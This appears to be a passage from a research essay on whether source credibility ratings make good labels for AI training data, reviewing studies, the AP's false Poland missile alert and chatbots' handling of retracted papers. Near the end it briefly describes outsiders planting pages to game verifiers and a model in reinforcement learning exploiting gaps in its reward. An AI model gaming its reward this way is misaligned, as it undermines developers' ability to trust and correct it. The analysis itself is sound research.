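A correct ranking of sources can produce labels that are little better than random guessing. Suppose one newspaper's articles are accurate 95% of the time and another's 85%, and a rater correctly scores the first paper higher. A developer collects equal numbers of articles from both, then labels all of the first paper's articles true and all of the second's false. The labels will be right for 95% of the first paper's articles and 15% of the second's, or 55% overall.

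A source rating can work well or badly for ranking outlets by average accuracy, labelling single articles, and labelling single claims. Researchers have tested the first two uses more directly than the third. They compared ratings with the judgements of people or programs, and did not train language models to answer questions.

### Ranking outlets

*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* reports an experiment in which Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model from Meta, judged articles without knowing which site had published them. The model compared each article with evidence from a Google search and gave a verdict of factual, mixed or misleading. A decision tree, a simple classifier, then used the verdicts on each site's articles to predict which of five factual-reporting levels Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) had given the site. It was right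 for 90% of the sites, and for 95% when recent articles counted for more.

Sites with different MBFC levels differ in the share of their articles that a language model judges factual. The differences may be small, though, because the tree learned its cutoffs from MBFC's own ratings. For cbssports.com, the model judged 16 of 18 articles (89%) factual, and the tree predicted "Mostly Factual". Giving more weight to recent articles raised the share to 90% and changed the prediction to "High", which matched MBFC's rating.

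The program also predicted MBFC's separate credibility rating. It wrongly predicted high credibility for Fox News, which MBFC rates low, because the only Fox News article in the sample was factual and neutral. High credibility was probably the right rating for that article. The program made no such errors on sites with eight or more articles in the sample.

### A test on 1,000 political articles

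Park, Mergerson and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, tested how well source ratings label individual articles. They took 1,000 articles that American outlets published between 1 and 10 February 2018, with equal numbers from left-wing outlets that NewsGuard rated as credible, left-wing outlets that it did not, and the same two groups of right-wing outlets.

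A journalism academic and two doctoral students, one of them a former professional fact-checker, practised the coding rules together, and the students then coded the articles. They checked claims against fact-checking sites, primary sources such as official statements and recordings of speeches, and reports in leading newspapers. They rated an article mostly true only if all its significant details were accurate and it presented opinion as opinion. They rated it a mixture if it had a misleading headline, or at least one major claim that was exaggerated, speculative, out of context or otherwise misleading. The paper counts both mixtures and mostly false articles as "fake".

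The coders set aside 93 articles that were not about American politics, 104 that favoured neither side and 97 whose facts they could not check. The researchers also left out 44 articles from CNN and NPR, which they classed as centrist, so the comparison covered 662 articles.

| | Fake articles | Real articles | Total | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rated outlets | 118 | 250 | 368 | 32% |
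| High-rated outlets | 72 | 222 | 294 | 24% |

The ratings matched the coders' verdicts on 340 articles (118 + 222), or 51%. Park and colleagues compare this to flipping a coin, as does Rutgers University's press release, *Rutgers Researchers Find Flaws in Using Source Reputation*.

The 51% agreement is partly a result of the study's design. More than half the sample came from low-rated outlets, but only 29% of the articles were fake. Even if every fake article had come from a low-rated outlet, agreement would have been only 73%. Calling every article real would have been right 71% of the time.

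A better measure is phi, the correlation between two yes-or-no labels. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match:

φ = (118 × 222 − 250 × 72) / √(368 × 294 × 190 × 472) = 0.08

The last two numbers under the square root are the totals of fake and real articles. A phi of 0.08 means the rating accounts for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

Dropping every low-rated outlet from this collection would remove 118 fake articles but also 250 real ones. The share of fake articles would fall from 29% to 24%.

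### The outlet matters more than its label

The outlets themselves differed far more than the averages suggest. These are the 12 that had more than 20 articles in the sample:

| Outlet | Politics | NewsGuard rating | Fake articles | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontPage Magazine | Right | Low | 18 of 23 | 78% |
| Palmer Report | Left | Low | 47 of 63 | 75% |
| News Busters | Right | High | 32 of 79 | 41% |
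| CNS News | Right | High | 10 of 31 | 32% |
| Infowars | Right | Low | 13 of 43 | 30% |
| National Review | Right | High | 9 of 37 | 24% |
| Breitbart | Right | Low | 18 of 80 | 23% |
| Politicus USA | Left | High | 8 of 47 | 17% |
| Bipartisan Report | Left | Low | 12 of 76 | 16% |
| Shareblue | Left | Low | 7 of 62 | 11% |
| Salon | Left | High | 4 of 76 | 5% |
| CNN | Centre | High | 0 of 39 | 0% |

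If you pair each of the six low-rated outlets in this sample with each of the six high-rated ones, the low-rated outlet has the worse record in 23 of the 36 pairs, compared with the 18 expected by chance. So the ratings were not very good at ranking these outlets either.

Three outlets, FrontPage Magazine, Palmer Report and News Busters, account for the whole gap between 32% and 24%. They published 97 of the 190 fake articles. Without them, the share of fake articles is 19% for both low-rated and high-rated outlets.

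In addition, a low rating predicted more fake articles only among left-wing outlets. There, 32% of articles from low-rated outlets were fake, compared with 12% from high-rated ones. Among right-wing outlets, the figures were 32% for low-rated outlets and 36% for high-rated ones. Palmer Report accounts for most of the difference among left-wing outlets, and News Busters for all of the difference among right-wing ones.

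The outlet that published an article accounts for about 22% of the variation in accuracy, although with this many outlets chance would account for about 2%. Whether the outlet was rated high or low accounts for only 0.7%. An outlet's track record can therefore help predict accuracy even when its rating does not.

The difference matters when a source rating is used as a prior. The same verifier as before flags 80% of fake articles and 5% of real ones. When it flags an article in this sample, the chance that the article is real is 0.16 for a high-rated outlet and 0.12 for a low-rated one, so the rating has almost no effect. If the prior comes from the outlet's own record instead, the chance is 0.53 for Salon and 0.02 for FrontPage Magazine. These records are rough because they cover only ten days, and FrontPage Magazine's includes only 23 articles. But checking a sample of each outlet's articles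 would probably give a developer a better prior than the two-way label.

Park and colleagues did not test NewsGuard's exact scores, which might predict more than the two-way label does. They also can't show how well a rating predicts accuracy on sport, science or local news.

### How much the study's choices matter

Some changes in method affect the result more than others. Putting CNN and NPR back in raises agreement to 54% and phi to 0.12, because the coders found nothing fake in the two outlets' 44 articles.

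Nobody coded the 104 neutral articles for accuracy. They are probably more accurate than the partisan ones, since they are less likely to contain exaggeration. If all of them were real and came from high-rated outlets, agreement would rise to 60% and phi to 0.19. If all were real but came from low-rated outlets, the figures would fall to 47% and 0.04. The 97 articles that the coders could not check may also have hidden a difference, because sites that rely on rumour and unnamed sources are hard to fact-check.

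Only 21 of the 190 fake articles were mostly false, and the other 169 were mixtures of true and false. This probably lowers the correlation, because NewsGuard gives the most points for avoiding false or badly misleading content, while exaggerated claims and misleading headlines are common in partisan writing at both high-rated and low-rated outlets. The paper doesn't say which outlets published the 21 mostly false articles. If they were all low-rated, the rating would be a useful warning against the worst articles. Even then, agreement would fall to 48% if only mostly false articles counted as fake, because nearly everything on the low-rated sites would count as real.

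The ten-day window could have raised or lowered the correlation. An outlet that exaggerated one big story in that time would look worse than it usually is, and a lucky outlet would look better. A longer sample would measure each outlet's record more reliably, but there is no obvious reason it would raise the correlation.

Mistakes by the coders would lower phi. In a test on 110 articles, the coders' agreement on accuracy was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A standard correction for that much noise raises phi from 0.08 to about 0.10. The coders could also have made the ratings look better than they are. Park and colleagues hid the outlets' names when the coders judged political leaning, but don't mention hiding them when the coders judged accuracy. A coder who recognised an article as coming from Infowars might have looked harder for errors.

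Every outlet in the sample except CNN and NPR was partisan. The sample included no news agencies, and Park and colleagues removed satirical sites. A wider range of outlets would probably raise the correlation, as it does the correlation between raters, but by how much is unknown. The narrow range is more relevant to a developer who has already excluded the worst sites and wants to choose among the rest.

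### From articles to claims

One false statement can make a whole article count as fake. Suppose every article makes 20 checkable statements and counts as fake if any of them is false. If the errors fall at random, an outlet with 32% fake articles would have 1.9% false statements, and one with 24% would have 1.4%. About 98% of the statements from each kind of outlet would then be true, and the correlation between an outlet's rating and the truth of a single statement would be about 0.02.

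These figures are only an illustration, because real errors cluster and some articles make far more claims than others. But they show why a rating that poorly predicts whether articles are accurate may be even worse at predicting whether sentences are true. A developer who deleted the low-rated outlets would delete mostly true sentences.

How well source ratings predict whether claims are true is hard to test directly because fact-checkers have checked few claims from most outlets. *CRED-1* (2026) lists 2,672 sites with low credibility. Only 67 of them, or 2.5%, had any claim in Google's index of fact-checks. The index held 332 claims from those 67 sites, 52 of them from trump.news.

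Published verdicts also skew towards "false", partly because fact-checkers do not publish every investigation, as *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) explains. If fact-checkers mainly seek out false claims at every outlet, their verdicts will make good and bad outlets seem more alike than they are.

The Monant dataset, which Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset*, built from 317,000 medical articles and 3,500 fact-checked claims, comes closest to a test at the level of claims. Programs labelled about 51,000 pairs of an article and a claim, as follows:

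1. One program judged whether the claim appeared in the article.
2. Another judged whether the article supported the claim, contradicted it or was neutral.
3. If the article supported the claim, the pair got the fact-checkers' verdict on the claim. If the article contradicted the claim, the pair got the opposite verdict. If the article was neutral or the claim had no verdict, the pair was "unknown".

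Credibility ratings for 70 of the 207 sites came from lists such as MBFC's. The last column below leaves out the pairs with no clear verdict.

| Pairs from | False | True | Unknown or mixed | False, among true and false pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable sites | 22% | 17% | 61% | 56% |
| Reliable sites | 17% | 20% | 63% | 46% |

The correlation is about 0.09, close to the 0.08 for political articles. Srba and colleagues conclude that a source's credibility is not enough to label an article, and that researchers need to assess the article's claims.

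The 46% for reliable medical sites, which include the World Health Organization's, covers only their statements about claims that someone chose to check, and 72% of the dataset's claims with a verdict were false or mostly false. It therefore doesn't measure how often those sites are wrong overall. Labelling errors also have a large effect. The program that judged whether articles supported claims was right only about 73% of the time, and confusing support for a false claim with debunking it would reverse whether the article was counted as right or wrong. If every error had caused such a reversal, the actual shares of wrong statements would be about 64% for unreliable sites and 41% for reliable ones, a much clearer difference than the measured 56% and 46%.

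Some claims are paired with articles that don't discuss them, which adds further noise. For example, the program that searched articles for claims matched "Omega-3 fatty acids decrease triglycerides" with articles about other effects of omega-3.

### Tweets about vaccines

Source ratings did much better in Sharma, Ferrara and Liu's *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse* (2022). They collected tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and gave each one the rating of the site it linked to. They compared the ratings with human labels for 256 tweets about claims that fact-checkers or news agencies had covered, and for another 150 tweets drawn from the whole collection. The source rating was wrong for 44 of the 256 (17%) and 23 of the 150 (15%).

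Some of the errors came from the tweets rather than the sites, such as when a tweet links to an accurate BBC article but draws a false conclusion from it.

Sharma and colleagues used the ratings as weak labels for tweets. They trained a classifier on all the labels and used it to flag tweets whose label seemed wrong or uncertain. They also compared each label with the user's community, since people who mostly share unreliable sites tend to retweet one another. The two checks together flagged 37 of the 44 wrong labels in the 256 test tweets, but also 56 correct ones. Removing or reversing the doubtful labels raised the final classifier's average precision, a measure of how well it ranked misinformation above reliable tweets, from 0.72 to 0.80.

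The ratings were good enough to start from, and the classifier improved when the researchers corrected them. But the human labels were not independent of the ratings. The annotators could see each site's name and rating, and were told to take the rating into account when they found no evidence either way. This must have raised agreement between the labels and the ratings somewhat.

Researchers still label social media posts by the ratings of the sites they link to. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) does this for posts on X, formerly Twitter, because the platform has to decide whether to recommend a post before anyone has checked it. The paper describes its labels as measures of the publisher's credibility. They covered only about 2.2% of the posts, because most do not link to a rated site.

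### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it judged | Agreement with the source rating |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 662 political articles | 51% |
| Srba and colleagues | About 18,000 pairs of a medical article and a claim | About 56% |
| Sharma and colleagues | 256 tweets about vaccines | 83% |

The choice of sites explains part of the difference. One list Sharma and colleagues used was NewsGuard's list of sites that had published false information about COVID-19. A site listed for publishing vaccine myths is likely to publish more, so its rating should predict the accuracy of its vaccine coverage well. Park and colleagues instead used general ratings to predict the accuracy of political coverage at outlets of similar partisanship.

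Sharma and colleagues also built their test set from clear cases. They searched for tweets about known myths and about Associated Press and NPR stories, which they took to be true. Reliable sites seldom promote a known myth, and tweets that repeat a news agency's story often link to a mainstream site. Most political articles fall between these extremes.

How well source ratings predict accuracy also depends on what counts as false. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* tracked 120 sites that fact-checkers and news organisations had identified as routinely publishing low-credibility material. In a sample of their articles, the vast majority contained some type of misinformation. In Park's sample, about two-thirds of the articles from low-rated outlets were real. Both findings can be right if the 120 sites were worse than Park's low-rated outlets, or if the study of bots used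 a broader definition of misinformation.

The two studies that found low agreement had problems that would reduce it. One covered a narrow range of outlets, and the other used unreliable automatic labels. In the study that found high agreement, the annotators could see the ratings, which could have increased it. The correlation on a typical mix of web pages is therefore probably higher than 0.08 and lower than the tweets suggest.

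A better test would draw articles at random from outlets with a wide range of scores, remove the outlets' names and have several people check each article. The cost is a serious obstacle. For *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, researchers paid six professional fact-checkers $10 each per article. At that price, checking 50 articles from each of 300 outlets would cost $900,000, and the estimate for an outlet whose articles are accurate 80% of the time would still have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

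### What classifiers learn from source labels

Developers could train a classifier on source ratings and use it to filter training text or to reward a language model's answers. They would hope that errors in the labels average out and the classifier learns what false articles have in common, but it may learn to recognize particular websites instead.

Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018), in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, trained a simple word-frequency classifier on about 20,000 articles from eight sources. They gave every article from a source the same label, which was trusted, satire, hoax or propaganda. They then tested the classifier on articles that people had checked one by one.

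One test set had 1,380 articles about the 2016 American election, taken from three left-wing, three right-wing and three mainstream Facebook pages. BuzzFeed journalists had checked the articles and rated 79% of them mostly true. The classifier's most common label was "hoax", even for the mostly true articles. It labelled mostly true articles "trusted" only negligibly more often than mostly false ones.

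The classifier did better on 145 articles about claims checked by Snopes, an American fact-checking site, usually labelling the false ones as hoax or propaganda. These articles covered many topics, whereas the BuzzFeed articles all covered the election. The classifier had apparently learned which topics and phrases are typical of disreputable sites. This helps to distinguish an article about a miracle cure from one about a budget, but it helps much less when two articles cover the same candidate and only one is accurate. A language model has to make that kind of choice whenever its training texts disagree.

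Park and colleagues found a similar drop. Earlier work had predicted source labels with 88% accuracy, but when they used the same kind of classifier and the same text features to predict article-level labels, accuracy was 75%. They give 59% as the accuracy of always choosing the most common label, but 73% of their coded articles were real, so always answering "real" would have done almost as well as their classifier.

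*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy et al., 2021) gives an example of the labels these classifiers learn from. In September 2018 the Daily Mail, a British newspaper that MBFC rated low for factual reporting, reported that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The report was accurate and very similar to coverage by highly rated outlets such as the BBC, but the dataset labels it unreliable. A classifier can therefore match the label only by identifying the Daily Mail as the source.

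Zhou and colleagues tested how much classifiers rely on such clues. They trained several, including RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to sort articles. They tested the classifiers on articles from the same sites as the training articles, as most research does, and then on articles from sites absent from training. In a third experiment, they shuffled the ratings among the sites so that the labels no longer reflected reliability.

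| Classifier and text | Same sites | New sites | Same sites, shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, headline | 77% | 67% | 66% |
| RoBERTa, headline | 85% | 70% | 74% |
| RoBERTa, headline and article | 97% | 80% | 95% |

With shuffled ratings, the only way to do well is to recognise the site and remember its label. RoBERTa still scored 95%, so its 97% with the real ratings is no evidence that it could recognise unreliable news. Its 80% on new sites shows that it had learned something more general, since guessing would score 50%. But its score on new sites ranged from below 60% to above 90%, depending on which sites the team held back. It did best on new sites that resembled a site with the same label in the training data. Its errors were concentrated in political news, while it did well on sport.

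Four years later, McElroy, de Oliveira and Brogly (2025), in *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024*, trained classifiers on 1.4 million articles from 579 sites. They labelled each article with the combined score that Lin and colleagues had calculated for its site, and split the articles into high and low quality at a score of 0.83. Their best classifier reached 87% accuracy. They describe dividing the articles into parts with the same mix of labels, but don't describe keeping each site's articles together, so the classifier may have recognised sites it had already seen. They also say that they measure perceived quality and do not check whether the articles are accurate.

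Even a test on new sites has the same limit as the test for TRACE, because the labels for those sites are also source ratings. In Zhou's test, a classifier that had never seen the Daily Mail would be marked wrong for judging the site's article about the lawsuit reliable.

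## What happens when a reliable outlet is wrong

An outlet that is right 95% of the time makes 50 false statements in every 1,000, and a developer who relies on the outlet's rating teaches a model that all 50 are true. These figures are only illustrative, because Park and colleagues measured error rates for whole articles, not single statements.

Rating outlets still helps a lot. If the developer also has 1,000 statements from an outlet that is right 60% of the time, the combined collection contains 450 false statements. Dropping the worse outlet removes 400 of them, along with 600 true statements, and reduces the share of false statements from 22.5% to 5%. But the remaining 50 all come from an outlet rated reliable, so nothing else in the scheme will catch them. They may also do disproportionate harm, since models in the implicit meta-learning experiment internalised a reliable source's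 false definitions more than an unreliable source's true ones. A verifier could find some of the 50, though in the earlier Bayesian example it flagged slightly more true statements than false ones at an outlet this reliable.

### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

An outlet that is right 95% of the time will get about 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. How much those errors matter depends on whether other outlets make the same ones. If five such outlets answer the same 1,000 questions independently, three or more of them will be wrong together on only about one question. If four of them instead reprint the fifth, all five will be wrong on the same 50.

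Training on text that contradicts itself can work a little like a majority vote. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in the other a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the total probability a model gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have written. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a 50% share.

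A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random, but 48.8% when they followed a consistent false rule, which amounts to no preference after adjusting for the solutions' lengths. The correct solution's advantage over random errors did not shrink when there were four incorrect solutions for each correct one. It kept 36% of the probability, although copying frequencies would have given it 20%. When consistent false solutions outnumbered correct ones by three to two, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at four to one it did so in 90%.

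The preference for truth over random error is modest, and on these problems it was absent in models smaller than 86 million parameters. Models also slightly preferred the correct answer to one kind of single-rule error, and Krestnikov could not explain why. Further runs with models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, but Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. A false rule that covers thousands of maths problems also differs somewhat from one false news story on hundreds of sites. The results on frequency are the closest match to the news case, and they suggest that a model will tend to favour whichever version appears more often in its training data.

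### A missile in Poland

On 15 November 2022 an explosion killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the border with Ukraine. That afternoon the Associated Press (AP) sent an alert, citing a senior American intelligence official, that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a NATO member. Its only source was anonymous. According to ThePrint, the AP sent the alert less than ten minutes after a reporter passed on the tip, because an editor believed a colleague had already vetted the source.

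According to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*, thousands of news outlets received the alert. Reuters repeated it and credited the AP. The version in Free Malaysia Today's *Russian missiles hit Poland, killing 2, says US intelligence* (2022) says that Reuters could not immediately confirm the information. Other outlets were less careful. A CBS correspondent said on air that the missiles could have been Russian or Ukrainian, but the network's tweet about his report said they were Russian.

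Shortly after midnight the AP warned newsrooms that three American officials now contradicted the story, and the following afternoon it replaced the story with a correction. The missile was Russian-made, but Ukraine had most likely fired it at an incoming Russian missile.

The table shows what each kind of rating could have recorded about the claim that Russia fired the missile. It assumes that the AP's source rating was as high then as it is now, and that a careful person did the checking.

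| Date | Evidence | Source rating | Claim rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2022 | One anonymous official; Russia denies it; Poland does not confirm it | Reliable | Not enough information |
| 16 November, early | Three officials suggest that Ukraine fired it | Reliable | Not enough information |
| 16 November, later | The AP's correction; NATO agrees with it; Ukraine's president does not | Reliable | Probably false |
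| September 2023 | Polish prosecutors find that the missile was Ukrainian | Reliable | False |

The claim rating does better at every stage, but it takes ten months to become final. Ukraine's President Zelensky denied on 16 November that the missile was Ukrainian, according to The Kyiv Independent, so a checker that day still faced conflicting evidence. The Kyiv Independent's *Polish government confirms Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish soil* reports that the investigators concluded Ukraine had launched two missiles at a Russian one and one of them had strayed across the border.

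An automatic verifier could have made a different mistake on the first afternoon. The AP's alert accurately reported that an official had said Russia had hit Poland. A program that checked only whether the official had said this could correctly mark the claim as supported, but readers, and probably a model in training, would conclude that Russia had hit Poland.

The error had little visible effect on the AP's source ratings, and it isn't obvious that it should have had more. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Associated Press (AP News)*, updated in April 2026, gives the agency 0.8 for factual reporting, which is "High". MBFC doesn't count errors that an outlet has corrected. If this one had counted as a failed fact check, it would have raised the score to 1.2, which is still "High". Ad Fontes Media's *AP* gives the agency 44.28 on a scale from 0 to 64 and calls it reliable.

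The AP dismissed the reporter and, according to Polskie Radio, called the story an "egregious mistake". MBFC's page cites a reporter's dismissal for unsubstantiated claims as evidence that the AP does not tolerate misinformation. That conclusion about the AP is reasonable, but it doesn't help a developer whose training set contains the false story with a high score attached.

### Where the correction went

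Whether a correction reaches a training set depends on which copy of the story the developer collects, and when. The AP's customers handled this story in different ways:

- Boston.com replaced it with the Associated Press' *Correction* (2022), which is two sentences long.
- The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) carried an updated version, which says that later assessments contradict what the official first told the AP.
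- An Irish site, BreakingNews.ie, still had the original by Leicester, in *Russian missiles crossed into Poland, killing two*, without a correction in June 2026.
- A public broadcaster in Philadelphia still had WHYY's *Russian missiles cross into Poland during strike on Ukraine* without a correction in November 2025.

The last of these also goes further than the alert. It attributes to the official the claim that missiles crossed the border, but states as fact that Russian weapons had landed in a NATO country for the first time in the war.

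A developer who collected all four pages on the first evening would probably have had four versions of the false story, while one who collects them now gets two corrected versions and two false ones. A program can't tell from the false pages that the AP has withdrawn them, and each page gets its site's rating. Removing duplicates wouldn't reliably help, since a program that keeps one copy of each article could keep an uncorrected one.

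A large model's training data probably includes enough later coverage for the model to get this story right, because the false alarm became news. Most errors attract far less attention. If a newspaper confuses hospital cases with patients and then quietly corrects the sentence, no other outlet will write about it, and earlier copies of the article may all still contain the error.

Some errors also last longer. In January 2021 the Washington Post reported that Donald Trump had told an elections investigator in Georgia to "find the fraud". Putterman (2021) explains in *What Trump told Georgia election officials* that the quotation came from one state official, who had not heard the call. The New York Times and CNN used the same words, and VOA says numerous national outlets did so, citing the Post. The correction came two months later, after a recording turned up in a trash folder on an official's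 device.

During those two months a source rating would have marked the quotation as true, and a claim rating could hardly have marked it as false, because nobody outside the investigation had the recording. Once the recording was public, a claim rating had a clear advantage, because it could mark the quotation as false without rejecting the rest of the article. Most of the article was right. Trump did make the call, and he did urge the investigator to uncover "dishonesty", though he said the correction proved that the whole story was a hoax.

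### Retracted papers

A reputable scientific journal faces the same difficulty as the AP when it retracts a paper. Copies of the paper stay online, and other papers keep citing it, mostly with approval. Some journals publish the retraction as a separate document instead of replacing the paper, so a training set can contain both with nothing to connect them.

Retraction Watch maintains a public database of retracted scientific papers, which makes it possible to test whether language models have picked up the corrections. In an early test, *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to judge the quality of 217 well-known papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns. They asked about each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction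 or a relevant error. They also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It gave a positive answer about two-thirds of the time and, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, called a claim false only 1% of the time.

Newer models did somewhat better when asked directly about retraction. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

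| Model | Retracted papers it recognised |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) |

The models had evidently learned of some corrections. All three recognised the same 14 papers as retracted, where chance would have produced less than one such match, and they wrongly called a sound paper retracted only 28 times in about 48,800 answers. But when a model gave a detailed reason for a retraction, the reason was usually wrong. For example, Gemma gave fabricated data as the reason for a superconductivity paper's retraction, but the journal's notice concerned the origin of the materials and how the authors had measured and processed the data.

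The models may contain more information about retractions than the test showed. They were prompted to answer from the title and abstract, and many replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction, as if they had only looked for the word. Thelwall suggests that the models may store the information in a way that a title and abstract seldom bring out, in which case users would still seldom learn of the retraction.

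Tools that can search the web should have an advantage, since they can look up a paper's status. In the summer of 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). ChatGPT 5 answered all five correctly for 8 of the papers, and Claude for 7. Three tools sold specifically for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none. The marking was strict, and a tool got no credit for calling a paper "heavily criticized" without saying that it was retracted. Still, when the researchers only asked for an overview of a topic, the tools cited the retracted paper without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases.

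Chatbots have also done poorly at picking retracted papers out of a list. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of his unretracted ones. They seem to have judged partly by the author's name, which is a kind of source rating.

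A low rate of using retracted work can also be misleading. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested chatbots with questions based on 93 retracted papers about stem cells. ChatGPT based its answer on retracted work 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times, and DeepSeek once. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question was about, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers mainly because it didn't find them.

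None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better. The tests also don't measure how many false beliefs the models hold, because a retracted paper's findings can be true. Journals retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication and breaches of ethics as well as for error and fraud.

### Accurate stories that mislead

So far the outlet has printed something false. The study by Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, concerns stories that did harm without being false. It covers 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that were popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, when the site had about 233 million American users. It estimates their effect on people, and did not involve training language models. The researchers worked in four steps:

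1. In randomised experiments with 18,725 participants in total, they showed people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each one changed their intention to get vaccinated.
2. They asked other people to rate the headlines on qualities such as plausibility. What best predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for your health.
3. They used crowd ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of all 13,206 links.
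4. They combined each prediction with the number of Facebook users who had seen the link.

CIDRAP's *Study* reports that links fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged vaccine-sceptical stories lowered it by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much. A flagged link had a larger effect on each person who saw it, but flagged links received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views.

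The most viewed story was a Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine, and whose death American health authorities were investigating. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that the story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on Facebook see only the headline.

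The Tribune's story about a doctor who died after being vaccinated passes both kinds of rating. The Tribune scored 0.92 with NewsGuard in the data that Lin and colleagues compared. A verifier that split the headline into atomic claims would find that the doctor had been healthy, had received the vaccine and had died two weeks later, and that the death was under investigation. All four claims are true, so the headline's precision is 100%. But the headline misled people by suggesting, without stating, that the vaccine had probably killed the doctor.

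Removing every link that fact-checkers flagged would have cut views by 0.3%, and removing every site with a low credibility rating would have cut them by 5.1%. Together, the two filters would have left at least 94.6% of the views. Most of those were presumably harmless, but they included views of the Tribune's story.

Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) gives another example from Allen. The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 American election was about military ballots in the trash, most of them for Trump. The story was true, but the headline left out that there were only nine ballots, seven for Trump.

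The factor of 46 does not carry over to training a language model, because it depends on how many people saw each link. A page generally counts once in a training set however many people have read it, unless other sites reprint it. The estimate also relies on a prediction to scale up what people said they intended to do after seeing a headline. But a language model can still make the same kind of error. If it answered a question about vaccine safety with three true stories about deaths and left out how many people got the vaccine without trouble, it would mislead its user even though it would score perfectly for precision.

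### Do corrections and revised verdicts solve the problem?

People who favour source ratings can reply that reliable outlets correct themselves, as the AP did when it withdrew its story within about a day. They can add that the scores take this into account, since NewsGuard gives 12.5 of its 100 points for effective corrections.

But the points reward an outlet's habit of correcting errors, while a false sentence keeps its high score wherever it remains uncorrected. The reply works only if the developer collects the page after the correction, and from the outlet that made it. Waiting a week before collecting news would have kept the AP's own version of the missile story out of the training set. It would not have helped with the BreakingNews.ie copy, or with the Georgia quotation, which stood for two months. Developers could still use the corrections score to decide which sites to collect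 again later.

People who favour claim ratings can reply that a verdict is easy to revise. Changing the verdict on the missile claim from "not enough information" to "false" affects one database entry and none of the AP's other stories. This is an advantage over source ratings, where the only way to account for an error is to mark down everything the outlet prints.

Retractions are the best available test of this reply, because a retraction is a revised verdict on a single paper and the retraction database is public. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to the text of its report in the AI Incident Database, Consensus cited 18 of the papers without mentioning the retractions, even though the retraction database was public. After Consensus added retraction data from several sources to its search engine, the number fell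 to 5.

A revised verdict helps a system that looks it up while answering, but it does not change a model that has already trained on the old verdict. To correct that model, the developer has to find every text that repeats the claim, including those that word it differently, and then train the model again. Programs are not very good at finding such texts, as the labelling errors in the Monant dataset showed.

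Neither reply covers the Tribune's headline, because the newspaper had no false statement to correct and a fact-checker had no verdict to revise. NewsGuard gives 10 points for avoiding deceptive headlines, but a site that failed only that test would still score 90. Claim raters could check what a headline implies as well as what it states, as Full Fact's staff try to do by hand. An automatic verifier would have to write down the implied claim, in this case that the vaccine probably killed the doctor, and then look for evidence about the cause of death. The claim-by-claim verifiers used as rewards so far extract only what an answer states.

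## How each kind of rating can be gamed

The Chicago Tribune's headline passed both kinds of rating, although nobody was trying to game them. Some outsiders do try, such as a propaganda office or a company with something to sell, because they want models to accept what they publish. They can game source ratings by raising a site's score, or claim ratings by planting pages for a verifier to find.

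The model being trained can also game a rating without planning to. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward answers more likely regardless of how they earned the reward, so the model tends to exploit whatever the reward fails to measure. A verifier can do the same in its own training, for example by calling every claim false when most of the claims it trains on are false.

### Borrowed reputation

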